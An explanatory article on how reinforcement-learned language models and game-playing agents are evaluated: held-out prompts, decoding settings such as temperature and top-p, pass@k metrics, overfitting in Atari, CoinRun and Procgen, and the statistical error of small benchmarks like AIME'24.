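# Held-out prompts and matched decoding settings in the evaluation of reinforcement-learned language models and agents

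## What held-out prompts and decoding settings are

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and separate software picks a token according to those probabilities. Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities. Developers give the model tasks, score its attempts, and adjust its weights so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. To measure what the training achieved, they compare the model's scores on a set of test tasks before and after.

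Held-out prompts are tasks that developers keep out of all training and tuning and use only for measurement. A prompt is a single problem, such as a maths question, a game level or a software repository with a bug to fix. If the test tasks were also used for training, a higher score after training may reflect only remembered answers. Decoding settings are the rules the software uses to pick each token. If the untrained and trained models ran under different rules, some of the difference in their scores comes from the rules.

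### The training loop

Much of the recent work uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and supplies the reward. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, introduced the name while training a family of open models. Their programs compared final answers in maths with the known ones, and tested whether a response obeyed constraints written into the prompt. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book built around runs that failed, breaks one round of training into roughly these steps:

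1. Draw a batch of prompts from the training set.
2. For each prompt, let the current model produce a group of rollouts (complete attempts), and record the probability of every token it chose. Eight rollouts per prompt is a common number.
3. Run the checking program on each rollout. In the simplest case it returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. Turn the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than the others in its group.
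5. Adjust the weights so that tokens from rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable, and tokens from the rest less probable.
6. Copy the new weights to the software that generates the rollouts, and start again.

Step 4 is where algorithms differ. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), computes the advantage of rollout i from its reward r_i as

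A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In Verma's example, four attempts at a maths question earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two right answers get an advantage of +1 and the two wrong ones −1. If only one attempt in eight succeeds, the formula gives that attempt about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. If all the attempts agree, every advantage is zero. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) explains that training therefore stalls on problems the model already solves every time. It also stalls on problems the model never solves, as in one of Verma's runs, where the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps.

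Step 5 discourages large changes to the model. For each token, the algorithm divides the new probability by the one recorded in step 2 and multiplies this ratio by the advantage. It removes the incentive to push the ratio beyond a narrow band, typically within 20% of 1. Most versions also penalise the model for drifting far from its starting point.

### Why the training reward is not a test score

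Each round yields an average reward, but this is an unreliable score because the updates directly push it up on the prompts used in training, so it can rise whether or not the model improves at anything else. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter maths model, for 20 passes through the training problems of MATH, a collection of competition questions. After the fifth pass, the success rate on the training problems climbed from 68.69% to 77.06%, while the rate on MATH-500, 500 separate problems from the same collection, stayed at about 72%. Researchers dispute whether the base model had already been trained on MATH-500, so the 72% is not a clean measure of ability, but the gap still shows that training success can rise without a matching gain on other problems. *On the Implicit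 Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes a similar mismatch on a Qwen and a Llama model, where standard GRPO reached a much higher training reward than a modified version without a matching lead in test accuracy.

The training reward can also understate progress. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model trained on a single algebra problem, copied until it filled every batch. Accuracy on that problem approached 100% before step 100, yet the average score over six maths benchmarks rose another 3.4 points between step 100 and step 1,540. The near-perfect training accuracy also reflected agreement with a slightly wrong answer key, which gives 12.8 when the true value rounds to 12.7. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of 128 samples and 12.8 in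 6.3%.

Rewards often measure more than correctness. *Tülu 3* deducted 10 points from responses that did not finish within the length limit, so its average reward was not the percentage of right answers. Verma trained a search agent on a weighted sum of correctness, use of evidence, cost and other components. The reward held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, because the agent kept earning points for the other components.

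### Training, validation and test prompts

Developers divide their prompts into three sets. They use training prompts to update the model. During development, they check results on validation prompts (also called development prompts) to choose a learning rate, decide when to stop training, or pick which saved version of the model to keep, but they never update the model on these prompts. They use test prompts only to measure the model's performance, once those choices are final.

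Validation and test prompts should be separate, even though the weights learn from neither, because developers can use validation scores to choose which version of a model to keep. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), a fairly typical set-up, training lasts 1,200 steps with a validation run every 10, which gives 120 scores. Each score depends partly on luck, so if a developer kept the version with the best score, that score would be an optimistic estimate of how the version does on fresh prompts.

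Lambert and colleagues chose the final version of their 8-billion-parameter model by its scores on MATH and on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. They also kept a second suite of "unseen" tests that they did not look at while developing the models. It included IFEval-OOD, which has 52 new kinds of instruction. The final model scored 82.4 on IFEval and 24.3 on IFEval-OOD. Much of that gap may be because IFEval-OOD is harder, so the gains during training are more informative than the scores themselves. From the first fine-tuned version to the final one, the model gained 9.6 points on IFEval and 6.7 on IFEval-OOD, which fits the team's view that its recipe generalises well. The reinforcement-learning stage alone added 1.3 and 0.4 points, too little to support much of a conclusion either way.

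A prompt is held out only if the model has not been trained on it at any stage, including stages that someone else carried out. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, set aside 750 of 7,496 MATH problems for evaluation. They began some experiments from a half-trained model, so they made sure that the earlier run had excluded the same 750. Such a split can still be undone unnoticed by contamination, which is any route by which test problems, their answers or close copies reach the model.

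### Three questions a score can answer

Developers can use training prompts to check whether a model learned the tasks it trained on, and new prompts from the same source to check whether it can solve new tasks of the same kind. To check whether it can handle kinds of task it never practised, they need a test with different rules, tools or subject matter.

The same model can improve greatly on held-out tasks from its training environment and barely at all on tasks from other environments. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents (models that act in several steps and observe the result of each) in one of five text environments, including a shopping site, a simulated household and a crafting game. Training carried over well within an environment. A 7-billion-parameter agent trained only on easy shopping tasks improved from 17.4 to 77.5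 on the hard ones. Training mostly did not carry over to other environments. Depending on where an agent had trained, it gained 15 to 65 points on the test tasks of its own environment, while its average score in the other four changed by between −3 and +7 points.

A label like "out-of-domain" doesn't specify what kind of generalisation a test measures. *DeepSeekMath* applies the term to every benchmark except the two that its training questions resembled, including other maths tests. Moving to a new maths test is a much smaller change than moving from shopping-site tasks to household tasks.

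### Decoding settings

At each position the model produces a number z for every token, called a logit. Normally a token's probability is proportional to exp(z). A temperature T divides the logits first:

probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Sampling at temperature T is equivalent to raising the original probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most likely token. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding, which software usually offers as "temperature 0".

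Other settings cut off the unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most probable ones. Top-p ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the shortest list from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p drops every token whose probability falls below a chosen fraction of the top token's. In each case the software then rescales what remains. Take three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

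| Setting | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, nothing cut off | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Top-k with k = 2 (or top-p 0.7, or min-p 0.5) | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The cut-off rules agree here but can differ in other cases. If one token has a probability of 0.97, top-p at 0.95 keeps only that token, while top-k with k = 20 also keeps 19 unlikely alternatives. The rules also interact with temperature. At temperature 1, top-p at 0.65 keeps A and B. At temperature 0.5, the probability of A alone exceeds 0.65, so if the software applies the temperature first, top-p keeps only A, which is equivalent to greedy decoding at this position.

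The weights are the same in every row of the table. If token A leads to the right answer, the success rate rises from 50% to 66% to 100% as the temperature falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0. If token B does, the success rate falls from 30% to 24% to 0%. So a lower temperature raises the success rate when the model's most probable token leads to the right answer and reduces it when that token leads to a wrong one.

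Reinforcement learning can have much the same effect as lowering the temperature. *DeepSeekMath* compared its model before and after reinforcement learning, sampling at temperature 0.7 both times. Training raised the accuracy of a majority vote over several attempts, but not the chance that at least one attempt was right. The paper interprets this as a sign that training mainly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. If that is right, testing the trained model at a lower temperature than the original can add to the apparent gain in a way that looks just like the effect of training.

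Published settings vary considerably. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* validates at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 with one attempt per prompt. Wang, Yang and colleagues used temperature 0.6 on three small benchmarks and greedy decoding on three others, then averaged all six. Both choices are acceptable, but the two papers' scores can't be compared directly. Verma reports a case in which a change of mode reversed the result. On 30 competition problems, a trained 14-billion-parameter model scored 26.7% under greedy decoding, against 10.0% for its baseline. With "thinking mode" on, so that the model reasoned at length before answering, it scored 22.2% against the baseline's 45.8%. Thinking mode is more than a decoding setting in the narrow sense, and 30 problems are few, but a comparison under only one of the two modes would have missed the reversal.

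The output length limit is also one of these settings, because a response cut off before its final answer usually scores zero. In Wang, Steeves and Liu's runs with a 2-billion-parameter model and a limit of 2,048 tokens, about 30% of responses hit the limit. Greedy decoding does not guarantee identical results. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports that the same input gave different outputs when the number of prompts processed at once changed, so it kept that number fixed at 128.

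Training also uses a sampler to generate rollouts. If the sampler's settings differ from those used in the learner's calculations (sampler mismatch), the updates change.

### Scores for one attempt and for many

pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt. avg@k is that same rate averaged over k attempts at each prompt, so it estimates the same quantity with less luck in it. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a prompt that the model solves with probability p,

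pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the benchmark's score is the average over its prompts. In practice developers draw n attempts, count c successes, and work out what share of all possible sets of k attempts contains a success: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C counts combinations.

avg@8 and pass@8 look alike in a table and can be far apart. A model that solves every prompt half the time has an avg@8 of about 50% and a pass@8 of 99.6%. For large k the formula rewards even very rare success: a problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries has a pass@256 of about 92%. The two scores can also move in opposite directions. When Chen and colleagues continued training from the fifth pass to the twentieth, pass@1 on two harder maths benchmarks edged up from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Under greedy decoding the distinction disappears, since all k attempts should come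 out the same.

Repeated attempts average out the random variation in a model's answers to each prompt, but not the variation that comes from which prompts are in the test. For an accuracy near one half, Verma puts the 95% margin of error at ±16.3 percentage points with 36 questions and ±4.4 with 500.

### Small differences over many steps

An agent's task can take dozens of steps, so a small difference in accuracy per step can greatly change how many tasks it finishes. Suppose a household task needs 30 steps and fails if any step is wrong. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 0.98^30 of its tasks, or about 55%. At 99% per step, it finishes about 74%. Changing the temperature could raise accuracy per step by that one point without any training.

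This calculation holds only if steps fail independently and the agent cannot recover. Real agents can often notice a mistake and try again, which reduces the effect. Success also depends on the number of steps. Xi and colleagues found that training on easy tasks in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, cut a smaller agent's average from 10.76 turns to 4.19. At a 98% success rate per step, going from 11 steps to 4 would by itself raise overall success from 80% to 92%. The limit on turns is therefore another setting to match. Xi and colleagues let agents take up to 30 turns when training in the simulated household, but tested every agent, trained or not, with a limit of 20.

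## Game-playing agents tested on the levels they trained on (2011–2020)

Until about 2018, researchers usually tested a reinforcement-learning agent in the same environment it had trained in. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this habit with supervised learning, where researchers train a model on labelled examples and report its accuracy on examples they kept back. Reinforcement-learning researchers tested this way partly because they framed the problem as one where an agent keeps learning for as long as it acts, so there was no obvious point to stop training and start testing.

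### A warning about tuning to one benchmark

In 2011, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues gave an early warning about "evaluation overfitting" in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. They used the term for an algorithm that scores well in a test without doing well in the wider range of conditions the test is supposed to represent. Their extreme case is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an agent must get a weak car up a steep hill. Because researchers already knew the best way to drive it, someone could write that solution into a program that learns nothing, and it would beat every algorithm that does learn.

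Few people would cheat so openly, but Whiteson and colleagues thought that honest researchers could gradually end up doing something similar. A designer with a simulator can try any number of learning rates and starting values. With each attempt, the designer learns more about the environment used in the final test, so the algorithm becomes suited to that one environment.

Whiteson and colleagues proposed testing agents on many environments drawn from a distribution. In a helicopter-hovering task from a competition, the wind changed from trial to trial, so designers could not build in a fixed solution. In the open version of this method, designers know the distribution and can practise on as many samples as they like, but the test uses fresh ones. In the secret version, designers see only a fixed set of samples and a third party keeps the rest. They expected the secret version to work mainly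 in competitions, because comparing algorithms published years apart would require someone to keep the test hidden all that time.

They worried much less about an agent overfitting to its training data, which they considered "typically not a concern" because a simulator can always produce fresh data. But a simulator produces fresh data only if its runs differ, and in the most popular benchmark of the following years they did not.

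### Atari games that never varied

The Arcade Learning Environment lets agents play dozens of games written for the Atari 2600, a console that had no source of random numbers. In the original version of the benchmark, each game always started in the same state, and the same joystick moves always had the same result. An agent could therefore score well by finding one good sequence of moves and repeating it without using the images on the screen.

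*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with a program called the Brute. The Brute keeps a tree of all the sequences of moves and screens it has encountered, follows the best path found so far, and occasionally tries a random move to look for a better path. In an earlier comparison cited in the paper, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

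To defeat such programs, Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions. At every time step there is a fixed probability, which they set at 0.25, that the game ignores the agent's new choice and repeats the previous action. If a memorised sequence calls for a different action at each of ten steps, it has a 0.75^10 chance, or about 6%, of running as planned. After one deviation the Brute is in a part of its tree that it may never have explored. A Deep Q-Network (DQN), which is a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action from the screen, can react to whatever it now sees. The average scores in five games differ accordingly:

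| Game | Brute, no sticky actions | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no sticky actions | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Other researchers had instead varied the starting point, either by making the agent do nothing for a random number of steps or by dropping it into the middle of a game that a human had been playing. Machado and colleagues considered both methods weaker because the game is still deterministic from that point on and programs like the Brute still do well. In Freeway, waiting at the start makes no difference.

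Sticky actions came into wider use, and *Dopamine* (2018) made them the default in its software framework for reinforcement-learning research. In its tests, they usually lowered scores, but Rainbow, a stronger variant of DQN, outscored it with or without them.

Machado and colleagues also advised choosing an algorithm's settings on one group of games and testing it on the others. But within each game, they recommended scoring the agent by its average over the last episodes of training, so it was still tested on what it had practised. Sticky actions were therefore the only safeguard against an agent memorising a game.

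### Memorisation that survives noise

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether sticky actions would expose memorization in a neural network as they had in the Brute. They wrote a maze game that could generate any number of levels. In its simplest version, the agent walks around a 9-by-9 room, collects two objects worth +1 each, avoids two worth −1, and picks up a key worth 0.1 to finish. A perfect run scores 2.1, and an agent that fails to reach the key within 200 steps loses 1 point. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and kept a separate pool for testing.

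Every agent reached the full 2.1 on its training levels, so training scores could not distinguish the agents. On new levels, agents with a convolutional network (a common design for processing images) averaged −0.1 after training on 10 levels, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

Next, Zhang and colleagues made training levels with nothing general to learn. In each level, an object was randomly assigned either its usual reward or the opposite one. The assignment stayed the same every time that level came up, so agents could only know what to collect by remembering the level. With 1,000 such levels, the agents still averaged 2.0 in training, against −0.1 on ordinary test levels. With 10,000, their training average dropped to 1.2, which suggests that the networks were running out of capacity.

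Sticky actions hardly revealed this overfitting. When Zhang and colleagues added them to the training levels as a test, the overfitted agents still scored well. Even large changes in stickiness barely distinguished agents trained on 10 levels from agents trained on 10,000. Recordings of individual games suggest why. In one training level, the game moved an agent a square off its route, and the agent returned to it and continued. Zhang and colleagues compare the agent's memory to a "soft" lookup table, in which slightly different positions still lead to suitable moves. In an unfamiliar maze, the same agent took one nearby object and then stayed in its corner until time ran out.

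Random starts were not much better at detecting overfitting, since overfitted agents still scored well on average. In single mazes, a distant starting point could reveal overfitting in an agent trained on only 10 levels, but not in agents trained on many levels with randomised rewards, which had learned to navigate mazes and had memorised only which objects to take. Training with either kind of noise improved test scores a little, but agents could still fit the randomised levels almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues concluded that researchers should separate training and test levels even when the environment is noisy.

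Justesen and colleagues found much the same in a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*. Agents trained on one human-designed level averaged 6.97 out of 8 on that level. On the four other human-designed levels they averaged between −0.58 and 0.07, and on three of them they did worse than an agent pressing buttons at random. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also describes overfitting in continuous domains, where it was more prominent when the agents observed natural images.

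### CoinRun

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) built a platform game called CoinRun to measure how many levels an agent needs before it stops relying on memory. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the attempt, and the coin is the only reward. A program builds each level from a number called a seed, so the team could produce any number of training and test levels of the same kind.

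They used nine training sets. Eight had between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth had no limit, so that nearly every attempt took place on a new level. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps, which means that agents with fewer levels replayed each one more often. The team then tested the agents on unseen levels without further learning, averaged each score over 10,000 attempts, and repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. They did this for a small three-layer network and for a deeper one. The table gives the percentage of levels solved for six of the nine training sets:

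| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks scored about 33 points lower on new levels than on the training levels. The deeper network's gap shrank to about 2 points at 4,000 levels and nearly disappeared at 16,000, while the small network's gap was still 12 points at 4,000. Choosing among the nine small-network agents by training score would have selected the one trained on 100 levels, which scored lowest on new levels.

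These thresholds are specific to CoinRun. The same team also tested a maze game in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. In that game, the gap was still almost 12 points with 16,000 training levels and closed only at around 128,000.

Cobbe and colleagues also found that, with 500 training levels, making agents act more randomly during training raised their test scores more than any of the standard remedies for overfitting they tried. This effect is stronger than the one Zhang and colleagues saw in their mazes, but the two results are compatible. Randomness during training can make levels harder to memorise, even though adding randomness to familiar levels afterwards may not show whether an agent has memorised them.

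### Procgen

Results from one platform game and a few mazes gave little support for general conclusions, so *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on the full range of levels. In almost every game, agents overfitted strongly to small training sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, enlarging an already large training set also raised the training score, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to the mix of levels acting as a curriculum.

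They then copied the structure of Atari games. Each attempt began with level 1 of a fixed sequence instead of a random level. Completing a level led to the next, and any failure ended the attempt. Agents rarely got beyond the twentieth level. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, and their training scores rose as expected for an agent learning to play. For the test, the team kept the rules of the game but replaced the fixed sequence with randomly chosen sequences. The agents did so badly that the team judged they had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

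The result is so stark partly because the agents had practised on few levels, mostly the earliest ones. It shows that agents can produce a convincing learning curve without gaining any general skill, and Atari researchers had been relying on such curves. It does not prove that agents trained on Atari had learned equally little. Cobbe and colleagues called sticky actions a superficial fix because agents still keep meeting nearly identical situations.

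New levels from the same generator are also a limited test, because agents that win them may still fail on levels built differently. Justesen and colleagues trained agents on generated levels of Frogs, a version of the arcade game *Frogger*, and raised the difficulty as the agents improved. These agents won 57% of new generated levels at the highest difficulty, but none of five human-designed levels that were about as hard.

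### Random or most probable actions

Researchers also had to decide whether an agent should always take the action it rates highest during a test or sometimes take another at random. Machado and colleagues note that in Atari games, agents that occasionally act at random tend to outscore those that never do, though it is not obvious why. Researchers therefore often kept some randomness during tests.

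In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem with a guessing game. An agent sees a small picture of a piece of clothing and must name which of ten categories it belongs to. A correct guess ends the game. A wrong guess loses the agent one point, and it must guess again for the same picture, up to 20 times. The team trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures. It could learn the right answers for these pictures, and always giving the right answer is the best possible strategy. On a new picture, its first guess is sometimes wrong, and because the picture stays the same, the agent repeats that guess until it reaches the limit.

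Two simple changes to the agent's behaviour improved its results on new pictures without affecting its results on the training pictures. The agent could guess at random after a first failure, or try the categories in order from most to least likely.

The best amount of randomness follows from a short calculation. Suppose that category y is correct with probability p(y), and that an agent with no memory of its earlier guesses picks it with probability π(y). If y is correct, the agent needs 1/π(y) guesses on average. Its expected number of wrong guesses is therefore

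Σ_y p(y) · (1/π(y) − 1)

The values of π(y) must add up to 1. Under that constraint, the sum is smallest when p(y)/π(y)² is the same for every category, so π(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y). The agent should favour the likelier categories, but less strongly than if it chose them in proportion to p(y).

If a picture has only two plausible categories, with probabilities of 64% and 36%, the square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, so the agent should choose the likelier category 57% of the time.

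| Strategy | Chance that the first guess is right | Average wrong guesses, limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the likelier category | 64% | 7.2 |
| Random, in proportion to the square roots | 52% | 0.96 |
| The likelier category first, then the other | 64% | 0.36 |

Randomness lowers the score if only the first guess counts. If the agent can keep trying, repeating its best guess is by far the worst of the three strategies, because it never succeeds in the 36% of cases where that guess is wrong. Guessing randomly is better, and remembering which guesses have failed is better still.

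Ghosh and colleagues generalise this with an "epistemic POMDP". A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model of acting when part of the situation is hidden. In the guessing game, the agent sees the whole picture but doesn't know the true rule for labelling pictures, because its training examples fit many different rules. A new level is, in effect, an environment drawn at random from all those consistent with its training. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an agent's average score in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected score in the real test, provided its prior assumptions are right. The best strategy in such problems generally depends on memory, and the best strategy without memory may have to be random.

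More randomness is not always better, however. One of their proofs uses a branching path with a goal at either the far left or the far right end, each equally likely. An agent without memory should toss a coin at the first fork and keep going in that direction, which reaches the goal half the time. If it also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each later fork, its success rate on a path with 20 forks falls from 50% to under 7% per attempt. An agent that never acts randomly reaches the same end every time, so if the goal is at the other end, it never succeeds. The agent needs randomness only where it is uncertain, and a single setting that adds noise to every decision cannot provide that.

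The team also tried the idea on four Procgen games. They trained four linked agents on overlapping samples of 200 levels and combined them, keeping any action that at least one of the four favoured. On new levels, the combination clearly beat a standard agent in three of the games and matched it in the fourth. When trained on only 50 levels of Maze, the standard agent got worse on new levels as training went on, and ended below the random policy it started from. These results support the general theory more than they support random actions in particular, because the standard agent's training also encouraged randomness.

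### What carried over to language models

The practice of testing on separate tasks continued. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using different distributions for training, validation and final testing, and holding out whole scenarios as well as random seeds. For a program that manages a communications network, the held-out scenarios might be days of heavy load or failed links. Xi and colleagues' language-model agents had a problem similar to the failure on human-designed Frogs levels, as the agents' gains mostly stayed within the environment they trained in.

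The relation between the number of training tasks and general ability is different for language models. The game-playing agents began with no knowledge of their games, and ten mazes were far too few for them to learn to solve new ones. A language model has already learned a great deal from text before reinforcement learning starts, which is probably why Wang, Yang and colleagues could get broad gains in maths by training on a single algebra problem.

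Earlier training also makes it harder to know whether a test is new to the model. In CoinRun, a program generated the levels and the researchers controlled which ones the agent saw, so they could be practically certain that it had never seen a test level. Developers who start from someone else's language model usually have no record of what it was trained on. Adding randomness at test time is unlikely to make up for this. Sticky actions failed to expose agents that had memorized their mazes well, and by the same reasoning, a model that has strongly memorized an answer will often still give it at a higher temperature.

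The argument for random actions applies only to some language-model tests. When there is one guess, the best choice in Ghosh and colleagues' calculation is the most probable answer. A maths question marked on a single attempt is similar, although greedy decoding does not always produce the most probable final answer. Testing with pass@k is closer to the guessing game played without memory, since extra attempts help only if the answers vary. An agent that can read its failed attempts, and uses that record to rule them out, has less need of randomness.

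## Weak baselines and decoding choices in early language-model RL (spring 2025)

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a large reasoning model that gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning. Within a few months, many research groups had applied similar training to small open models and reported large gains on maths tests. They used standard benchmarks instead of their own training problems, which avoided the most obvious mistake of earlier work on game-playing agents. But each reported gain was the difference between two scores, and both depended heavily on how researchers ran the test.

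### Settings that varied from paper to paper

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, collected the settings that 21 open models' developers had used on AIME'24. This is the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a set of 30 hard competition problems. Some examples:

| Model | Training | Temperature | Top-p | Output limit (tokens) | Attempts per problem |
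|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Supervised | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 64 |
| OpenThinker-32B | Supervised | 0.7 | 0.8 | 32,768 | 5 |
| LIMO | Supervised | 0 | 1 | 32,768 | 1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | RL | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 16 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | RL | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 5 |
| LIMR | RL | 0.4 | 0.95 | 3,072 | 4 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | RL | 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 1 |

The developers also used at least seven software packages to run the tests and grade the answers. The number of attempts affects only how much a score varies by chance, while temperature, top-p and the output limit can change the average score.

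### How far a score can move without training

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested nine models, varying one condition at a time. Six had 1.5 billion parameters. One of these was R1-Distill-1.5B, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on R1's written solutions, and the other five were models that other groups had trained from it with reinforcement learning. The remaining three models had 7 billion parameters. The researchers kept temperature at 0.8, top-p at 0.9 and the token limit at 32,768, except when they were studying one of those settings.

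A seed fixes the software's random choices, so a new seed produces a fresh set of attempts. Over 20 seeds, the same model's score varied by up to 15 percentage points on AIME'24 and up to 13 on AMC'23, a test of 40 easier competition problems. AIME'24 has 30 problems, so one extra right answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the variation as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but with 30 independent attempts the standard deviation can't exceed about 9 points, so 15 is more plausibly the difference between the highest and lowest runs.

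Varying the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 changed average scores by up to 15 points, and varying top-p the same way changed them by up to 8. Higher temperatures tended to give better averages but more variation between runs. Higher top-p values also tended to improve averages, without the extra variation. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the best settings separately for each model, though other rules are also defensible.

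Some of this movement is chance. If single runs have a standard deviation of about 5 points, averages of ten runs have a standard deviation of about 1.6. The highest and lowest of eleven such averages would differ by about 5 points even if the setting had no effect. A 15-point swing is too large to be chance alone. It is less clear whether chance explains the 8-point swing, especially since it is the largest among nine models.

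AIME'24 scores varied across five computing clusters with different GPUs, by up to 8 points for one 1.5-billion-parameter model and up to 6 for R1-Distill-7B. By the same reasoning, chance would produce a spread of about 4 points among five averages of ten runs. GPUs can round numbers slightly differently, and one changed token early in a solution can change the thousands that follow. But there is no obvious reason why rounding would make wrong answers more likely, so the differences between clusters might well shrink with more runs.

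R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% on AIME'24 with each of two software packages, but S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. Each score is an average of only three runs, so the gap could be due to chance.

Lower output limits reduced accuracy, especially on problems that need long solutions. Answers close to the 32,768-token limit were almost always wrong. Even among answers the model finished, longer ones were wrong more often, so truncation explains only part of the link between length and error.

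A **chat template** is the set of markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to answer requests, did best with a maths-specific instruction inside their own template and lost accuracy without it. The template can hurt the performance of base models, which lack this training, and this became important in the dispute over baselines.

### Why more attempts can't replace more problems

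Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the n problems in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. The score then varies for two reasons. Another sample might have contained easier or harder problems (between-prompt variance), and on any one problem the model may succeed or fail by luck (within-prompt variance). With k attempts at each problem,

variance of the mean = (between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance / k) / n

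When each problem gets one attempt, marked right or wrong, the two variances add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall accuracy. The standard error of the mean over n problems is then √(p(1 − p) / n). For 30 problems at 30% accuracy, this is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) = 0.084, or about 8 percentage points, so the usual 95% margin is about ±16 points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues' figures for R1-Distill-1.5B give a rough idea of the two parts. The model averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Every run used the same 30 problems, so that variation comes only from the within-prompt part, which works out at 30 × 0.048², or about 0.07. The total is 0.287 × 0.713, or about 0.20, which leaves between 0.13 and 0.14 for differences between problems. The standard errors follow from the formula:

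| Problems | Attempts at each | Total attempts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 8.3 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 6.9 |
| 30 | 64 | 1,920 | 6.7 |
| 30 | Unlimited | – | 6.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.5 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.0 |

Extra attempts at each problem reduce only the within-prompt variance, so they add almost nothing once that variance is small. Extra problems also reduce the between-prompt variance. In this example, one attempt at each of about 46 problems would be as informative as unlimited attempts at each of 30.

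Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running small benchmarks at least ten times. This is still useful because it gives a good estimate of how the model does on those particular 30 problems.

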